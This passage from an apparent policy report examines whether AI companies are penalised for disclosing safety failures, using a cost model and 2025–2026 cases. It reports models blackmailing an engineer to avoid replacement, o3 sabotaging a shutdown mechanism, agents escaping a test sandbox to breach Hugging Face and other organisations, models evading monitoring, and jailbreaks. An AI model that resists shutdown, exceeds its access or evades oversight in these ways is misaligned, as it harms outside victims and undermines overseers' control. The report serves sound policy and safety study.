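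A company also has less reason to prevent violations if it faces almost no penalty for those it reports. Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity in some US states increased toxic pollution, while more limited protection tended to reduce it.

### A worked example

The following invented numbers combine the decisions to test and to disclose.

- A safety test costs the company 10 and is worth 30 to it, for example because the results help its engineers improve the model.
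- The chance that the model has a serious failure is 0.3, and the test will find it.
- If the company discloses the failure, it loses 100.
- If the company hides a failure it knows about, the failure surfaces with a chance of 0.2 and then costs 250, because people are angry about the cover-up.
- If the company never tested, a failure surfaces with the same chance but costs only 100.

The company compares the average net cost of each option, where a negative cost is a gain. The last row shows the results if legal protection cuts the cost of disclosing a failure from 100 to 40.

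| Option | Calculation | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip the test | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 | 6 |
| Test and hide a failure | 10 − 30 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 250) | −5 |
| Test and disclose a failure | 10 − 30 + (0.3 × 100) | 10 |
| Test and disclose with protection | 10 − 30 + (0.3 × 40) | −8 |

If disclosure is optional and there is no protection, the company tests and hides any failure, for a net gain of 5. If the law instead requires disclosure and the company obeys, testing has a net cost of 10 and skipping the test costs 6, so the company doesn't test. The public still learns nothing, and now the company doesn't know about the failure either. With protection, the company tests and discloses for a net gain of 8, even if no law requires it to.

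In this example, a company that discloses a known failure loses 100. If it hides the failure, it has a 0.2 chance of losing 250, which is an average loss of 50. The penalty for transparency is the difference, 50. Protection removes this penalty if it lowers the loss from disclosure to 50, the limit given by Kaplow and Shavell's rule. If protection lowers the loss to 40, the company is slightly better off on average than if it had hidden the failure.

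A higher chance of exposure can also remove the penalty for disclosing. If a known failure has a probability *q* of surfacing, a company that hides it loses 250*q* on average. A company that discloses it loses 100, so the two losses are equal when *q* is 0.4. Above that, the company discloses even without any protection or legal duty.

| Chance of exposure | Skip the test | Test and hide | Test and disclose | Choice if disclosure is optional | Choice if disclosure is compulsory |
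| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6 | −5 | 10 | Test and hide | Skip the test |
| 0.35 | 10.5 | 6.25 | 10 | Test and hide | Test and disclose |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | Test and disclose | Test and disclose |

Skipping the test costs 30*q*, where *q* is the chance of exposure, and this exceeds 10 once *q* is above one-third. A duty to disclose therefore works as intended only when *q* is between one-third and 0.4. If *q* is lower, the duty leads the company to skip the test, and if *q* is higher, the company would have disclosed anyway.

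The example so far assumes that the company obeys the duty to disclose even though there is no fine for breaking it. Suppose the government adds a fine for hiding a known failure, and the chance of exposure is 0.2. The company accepts the risk and keeps hiding failures until the fine reaches about 183, above which it stops testing. No fine of this kind gets it to disclose, because it is always better off skipping the test than disclosing.

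For fines alone to work, the government would also have to punish companies for not knowing about their failures, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest. Disclosure would be the cheapest option if hiding a failure brought a fine of more than 250 and a second fine raised a company's cost from 100 to more than about 167 when a failure it hadn't tested for was exposed.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they discover that it withheld information. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or discovery is more likely, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. The 0.4 threshold therefore makes most sense if the 250 consists of fines and lost business, not compensation to customers.

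### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI companies

The least certain numbers are how much a company loses by disclosing a problem and how much it loses if it is caught hiding one. Grossman assumed that buyers would never deal with the seller again, because this gives the seller the greatest incentive to mislead them. But AI developers sell to the same business customers for years and release several models in that time. A reputation for candour could reduce the loss from each disclosure, and a discovered cover-up could hurt sales of later models. Both effects would lower the threshold for disclosing.

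The company in the example can also skip testing entirely. A frontier developer can hardly do that, because it needs tests to build a working model and has promised some of them in its safety framework. A duty to disclose is more likely to affect voluntary searches, such as Anthropic's review of its old test runs. A company could also run an easier test, or stop before trying the most effective attacks.

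Testing may make exposure more likely, as Pfaff and Sanchirico assume. It leaves logs, and employees who learn about a failure may report it. Suppose a failure has a 0.35 chance of surfacing if the company has found it by testing, and a 0.2 chance if the company never tested. Testing and hiding the failure then costs 6.25, compared with 6 for skipping the test, so the company stops testing even though no law requires disclosure. Stronger protection for whistleblowers could therefore discourage some testing unless the company also had a cheaper way to disclose.

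The assumption that companies obey disclosure laws is also doubtful. If the chance of discovery is one in five, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident, which is trivial for a large developer.

A safety result is also harder to check than the number of apples in a box. A developer can publish a jailbreak score that is accurate but flattering and still not tell customers what they most need to know, so the choice between disclosing and hiding is less clear-cut than in the apple example.

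In models of product disclosure, customers punish silence because they would suffer the harm themselves. But many of the worst potential harms from AI would fall on people other than the customer. A company that uses a model to write software loses little if someone else uses it to make a biological weapon, so the company has little commercial reason to demand the results of the biology tests. Unravelling is therefore weakest for some of the risks that matter most to the public.

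Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each company sells a different product, so one company's disclosure doesn't affect the others. But different companies' AI models and testing systems often share weaknesses. OpenAI bore the burden of the disclosure that prompted Anthropic's review, while much of the benefit went to Anthropic and the public. Even without a penalty for transparency, a company that considers only its own interests may disclose too little.

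## What has disclosure cost companies in reputation, politics and business?

The clearest consequences of disclosure so far are alarming headlines and political attacks, and Anthropic has received a disproportionate share of both. There is much less evidence that any AI company has lost customers or investors because of disclosure. Many of the political attacks are about a company's views on regulation, not its test results, so they aren't strictly penalties for transparency.

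### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card included the company's first broad assessment of a model's misalignment. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

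The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

The 84% figure applies only to a situation that Anthropic built to bring out this behaviour. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so Anthropic let it choose only between blackmailing the engineer and accepting being replaced. The company described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, and saw no sign of them in ordinary use.

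Anthropic published other findings that could embarrass it. When testers gave the model control of a computer, told it to "take initiative" and showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, it often locked those users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it believed further training had largely fixed. Part of the fix was restoring a training dataset that the company had accidentally left out.

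The blackmail dominated the coverage. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared the day after the release. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure but not the test conditions. Some reporters explained the conditions further down in their articles. Fortune (2025), for example, noted that the model behaved this way when testers had denied it ethical options.

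Goldman (2025) reports in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that many people on social media criticised Anthropic over the model's "ratting behavior". Some said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

Nearly all of this reputational damage counts as a penalty for transparency. The blackmail happened only in tests, with invented people, so it would have done Anthropic almost no harm if the company had not disclosed it.

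Models from Anthropic's rivals behaved similarly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published the following month, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a modified version of the scenario. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, the same rate as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The first headlines had singled out Anthropic for behaviour common across the industry because Anthropic had tested for it and published the results.

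Goldman thought other companies would probably respond to the backlash by revealing less. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But both happened before the Opus 4 card came out, so the backlash can't have caused them. OpenAI has since published many unflattering results, including Astra's ability to evade monitoring. This is evidence against her prediction, but it isn't decisive, because outsiders can't see the results a company decides not to publish.

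Staying silent also gives a company limited protection when outsiders can run their own tests. A few days after the Opus 4 release, OpenAI faced an alarming story about its o3 model without having disclosed anything. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, announced that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even after testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

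### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he believed was hurting startups.

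The economic argument behind this charge is that much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors and written policies whether it has ten customers or ten million. A large developer can easily afford them but a startup may not be able to, so a rule can leave the large developer better off even though it costs both of them money.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge a month later about a specific disclosure. Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun believed the real target was open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor or withdraw an open model once people have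 copies, so a rule making developers responsible for misuse could make such models impossible to release. Meta had an interest in the outcome because it had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

The most recent critic is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate it. Ferguson replied the following week that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

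Ferguson is concerned about the combination of the two requests. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and such agreements tend to collapse anyway if new companies can enter the market. An exemption would allow the agreement, and strict regulation could keep new companies out.

Amodei answered Sacks in a public statement in October 2025. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. On the slowdown, a spokesperson said Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026).

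Amodei's reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but a weaker one to LeCun's complaint, because a revenue threshold doesn't help a large company that releases open models. Startups that buy Claude are also different from startups that hope to compete with it, and a successful competitor would eventually cross the threshold.

Anthropic's record on legislation fits more than one explanation. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed California's SB 1047 and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic did eventually tell Governor Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs. If it had mainly wanted to burden its competitors, it should have preferred the stricter bill. But SB 53 mostly requires documents that Anthropic already published, so a company that wanted rules it could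 meet with little extra effort would have made the same choice.

Anthropic's motives for publishing also have no bearing on whether its test results are correct. Other researchers can check the blackmail result by repeating the test.

Of these three attacks, only LeCun's responded to a disclosure about how people had used a model. Sacks and Ferguson objected to what companies say about policy. A developer that stayed out of politics could publish all its jailbreak scores without giving either of them grounds to object. But the companies that publish the most also tend to lobby the most, and critics rarely separate the two. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, argues that no company has had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally", but her list of events mixes essays and calls for a slowdown with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

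The Pentagon dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so any business Anthropic lost as a result was due to that refusal rather than to disclosure. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is more closely connected to disclosure. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of AI security incidents.

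### Customers and revenue

Nobody appears to have publicly measured how many customers any AI company has lost or won because of its safety disclosures. Revenue figures show only that any losses haven't been ruinous. When Anthropic published the blackmail result in May 2025, its revenue was about $3 billion a year, according to Reuters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic might have grown slightly faster with a blander system card, but demand for AI rose so quickly that the difference would be impossible to see.

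That third quarter is a better test, because it was when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems. Its growth slowed to 45% over three months. Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, and doesn't list the disclosures as a cause. By his account, OpenAI did better than Anthropic that quarter, even though it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. If customers punished companies heavily for disclosed incidents, OpenAI should have suffered too.

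The companies' messages to customers suggest that they worry more about safeguards that interrupt people's work. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, but in September 2026 it advertised that its new models would trigger 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's commercially friendly tone with OpenAI's more sober one.

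A competitor could also use a developer's published failures to win over that developer's customers. No frontier developer is widely known to have done this with another's system card, although it could happen unnoticed in private sales meetings. Salespeople may avoid it because quoting Claude's blackmail rate, for example, would invite questions about their own company's models.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

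Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. Its risk section contains about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Some of the warnings are about the technology itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also acknowledged that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Anthropic's system cards depend on such measurements.

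Anthropic also warned that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists forms this might take, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy and did not promise investors that it would say less.

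According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. This warning, too, concerns the company's limits on military use.

None of these warnings is evidence of an actual loss. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a material risk but rarely for including a remote one, so its lawyers have an incentive to list too many. Even Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose products are not generally considered a threat to humanity's survival, used about 50,400 words to describe its own risks.

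Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was not candid enough. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the wish to attract investors made Anthropic less open, even in a document that journalists found extraordinarily open.

The uproar over AI safety in September 2026 did not appear to threaten Anthropic's plans to go public. Several sources still expected the company to list that year, according to *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026).

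If a developer is publicly traded, researchers can compare the change in its share price with the rest of the market on the day it publishes bad news, but this would overstate the penalty for transparency. When a developer discloses a serious flaw, investors expect repairs, lawsuits and lost sales that the flaw might have caused anyway. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to compare flaws that companies disclosed with similar flaws that someone else exposed.

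### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the external safeguards switched off. Both published their findings in August, so neither company had to go first.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in Anthropic's scenarios.

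OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more but made far more mistakes. Which approach suits a customer better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

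In the joint exercise, two competitors published each other's failures, and neither appears to have suffered commercially. A company that publishes a bad result alone in a system card can look worse than rivals that have the same weakness but don't disclose it, as Anthropic did in May 2025. The joint exercise let readers see results for both companies, and neither company could choose only the tests on which its own models did well.

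The comparisons weren't entirely fair, though, because each company had developed its tests while working on its own models. The exercise also covered only two companies, both of which already published a good deal. A developer with worse results would have more reason to refuse to take part.

### How candour can pay

Some people who decide which models to use like reading about models' failures. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models on his blog, called the Opus 4 card "so much fun" and quoted the blackmail test at length. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, argued that people like him need such information to track the technology and prevent harm. Such readers are a small minority of users, but others often rely on their recommendations.

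Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform, told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on other developers. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". If it works, rivals have to publish too, and the first company to disclose no longer stands out. OpenAI took part in the cross-tests three months later, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that Anthropic's pressure was the reason.

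A reputation for taking safety seriously can also attract staff. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, publicly complaining that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's reputation rests on its research and its founders' history as well as its publications, so it is hard to say how much the publications help it recruit.

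Companies may publish alarming test results for the publicity. This is plausible for tests of dangerous abilities. A model that can break into well-protected systems worries officials, but it also impresses companies that want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. A high score on a hacking test therefore advertises the model, even if the developer publishes it as a warning.

Marketing is a poorer explanation for why companies publish results about misalignment. Some readers may take a model's attempt at blackmail as a sign of intelligence, but few businesses want an assistant that might threaten their engineers. Jailbreaks have even less appeal, since they show that a product's safeguards don't work. If companies respond to these incentives, they will be more willing to publish evidence that their models are powerful than evidence that the models are beyond their control.

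## Have regulators and courts used disclosures against the companies that made them?

Regulators have used AI companies' disclosures against them, so far mainly to open inquiries and make demands. As of early December 2026, none of the cases below had led to a publicly reported finding that a company broke the law. The harshest measure, a government order in June that took two Anthropic models offline, followed a jailbreak that Amazon found.

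A complaint against a company can be about its conduct (what it or its model did), its delay in reporting, or its candour (whether what it said was true and complete). The table shows which of these apply to the main cases of 2026.

| Action | Did the evidence come from the company's own disclosure? | Was that disclosure voluntary? | Main complaint | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June | No. Amazon found the jailbreak | Not applicable | Conduct | Lifted after 18 days |
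| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, August | Partly. Hugging Face had already reported the breach | Yes | Conduct | Open inquiry |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation, confirmed in September | Not at first. It began before the July disclosures | Not applicable at first | Not stated | Open inquiry |
| White House demand to Anthropic and other companies, October | Yes | Yes, as far as any statute is concerned | Conduct and delay | No penalty announced |
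| Eight states' suit against OpenAI, October | Mostly no. It concerns alleged harm to users | Not applicable | Candour and conduct | Pending |
| Non-profits' suit against five companies, November | Partly. It cites company leaders' warnings | Yes | Conduct | Pending |
| European Commission's planned investigations | Largely yes | Public disclosures were; OpenAI's report to the regulator may have been compulsory | Conduct, and the adequacy of OpenAI's report | Formal stage not yet open |

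### The June export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart, to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using the models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

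The government's letter did not give details of its security concern. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before to warn that people could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also traces the order to Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

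Someone other than Anthropic therefore disclosed the finding that prompted the order. A published finding may also have contributed. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute posted on X that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work across a wide range of harmful requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether his post had influenced the government.

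The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a foreign telecoms company access to the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the threat had not been needed to get the company to withdraw that access.

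The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that it had tested eight other models, most of them older and weaker, and that all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to test.

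Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct, because they thought it should not have released the model in that state. But one of them told Axios that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway. Anthropic had warned publicly at the launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The official was holding a weakness that Anthropic had disclosed against it, although competitors' models have the same weakness. This is the closest the June case comes to a penalty for transparency.

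The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described this as the start of a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to show them its misuse reports before publishing them. Both promises give the government more or earlier information, but they don't give the public any more.

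Security researchers worried about the precedent. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who thought the government had in effect ruled that American models could not do defensive security research. The order may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks to officials. Anyone who finds one now knows that a report could get the model taken off the market, so a tester who only wants the developer to fix the flaw may not file one.

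### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The models had reduced safeguards and no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this server as a message board, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and told each other how to do the same.

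OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents began looking for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. Most already had the correct string by then, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could not have improved their scores by breaking in.

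The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

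OpenAI's disclosure therefore revealed who was responsible for a break-in that the public already knew about. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would have kept investigating, with thousands of the agents' actions on record, and might well have traced them to OpenAI. A discovered cover-up would have been much worse for the company than an admission five days after the break-in was announced, so only part of what followed the disclosure can count as a penalty for transparency.

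OpenAI's later disclosures revealed more than Hugging Face could have discovered alone. In its first post on the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had found the activity internally. In its fuller account of 26 August, the company added that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same server on 5 July had not understood what this meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs. Axios put the missed warning signs in its headline, and a plaintiff would need them to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach.

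Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by asking OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face did not sue.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced on 24 August that he had subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) criticises the company's conduct, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". But the legal basis is the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation* (2026). Under such a law, investigators would compare what OpenAI told customers about its safety with what it later admitted. Marshall acted two days before OpenAI published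 its technical report, so the report cannot have prompted the subpoena, though his office can now use it.

### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's case is a better test of the consequences of disclosure, because the victims didn't know that anything had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It describes how Claude models broke into three organisations during hacking exercises, after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

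In the incident with the most serious impact, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

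At first Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew this explanation on 9 September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. In the reruns, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

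Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

The company attributed both errors partly to its wish to publish quickly. Any developer that reports within days will probably get some of its explanation wrong, and an investigator may later call the first version misleading, but officials can complain about the delay if it waits until it is sure. A law can reduce the legal risk of reporting early by excusing mistakes made in good faith, as SB 53 does for statements about catastrophic risk.

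The July disclosures drew a political response within days. CFO Dive reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for congressional hearings after Anthropic's announcement and wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". She was already sponsoring a bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. She criticised the lack of rules, not Anthropic's decision to publish, but the disclosure gave her a second case to cite alongside OpenAI's.

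### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The disclosures did not cause this investigation, which officials said began before OpenAI's announcement in July, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026). The agency was reportedly drafting civil investigative demands, which can compel a company to produce documents and testimony, but Brinsa knew of none sent by 7 October.

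The FTC has not said which products it is examining or what it suspects. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) points out that an inquiry does not mean the companies will face charges.

The disclosures could still affect how the investigation ends. The FTC can act against two kinds of practice, and candour has a different effect on each:

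- **Deception** means a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer tells business customers that its agents run in isolated environments, its own incident reports could help show that this was false.
- **Unfairness** means a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, which customers cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh. An incident report could help prove the injury. In September, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users to outside websites.

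A company that says nothing can still face an FTC case for deception or unfairness. The FTC's definition of deception includes omissions, and its policy statement on unfairness mentions sellers who withhold critical information or never generate it. The agency could therefore, in principle, pursue a developer that had neither tested its model nor warned anyone. But it would first have to learn of a risk that called for a warning, which is much easier when the company has published a timeline.

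The FTC also plans to request information from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. This could make developers warier of outside reviewers. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts of its incidents and many others, and to let employees share confidential information with it. A company that expects the FTC to request a reviewer's files may offer much narrower access, which would make the public review less informative.

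### The visa applications and the police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some smaller incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. The company considered them much less severe than the break-ins and judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

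Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials soon identified two of the organisations.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had sent the department 20 incomplete visa applications. A department official said that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

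The other was the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came across a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never passed on to them.

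The White House reacted far more severely than the State Department. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI that President Trump had announced five days earlier, issued a statement about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations affected, and to help "any harmed Americans". It also said that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage, and that this was "not optional". It warned that the government would not tolerate late notification, inadequate correction or a failure to take responsibility.

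The White House's word "fraudulent" is a strong one for what Anthropic described. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's staff meant to send the government false information. The model used the real form only after its practice copy failed to load. The White House may have meant only that the applications were false. But the word carries more stigma than "mistaken" or "unauthorised", and a prosecutor or plaintiff could quote it.

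The statement did not explain how the government would enforce its demand or punish a company that ignored it. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord that their executives had signed at the White House on 29 September. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for AI contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models caused before their release. Anthropic was therefore being criticised under an expectation the government had only just set out, for events that had mostly happened before the accord.

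The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting the following week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of its leaders, to design a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC, so companies that report to the task force will also be reporting to the head of an agency that is investigating some of them. Unless there is a limit on how the government may use these reports, the companies' lawyers will probably advise them to write as little as possible.

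According to Hoefer, the Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, and the company reported it to the police in early October. Penalising delay after discovery encourages companies to report faster, but measuring delay from the event itself exposes a company to criticism for every incident it finds when it searches its old records.

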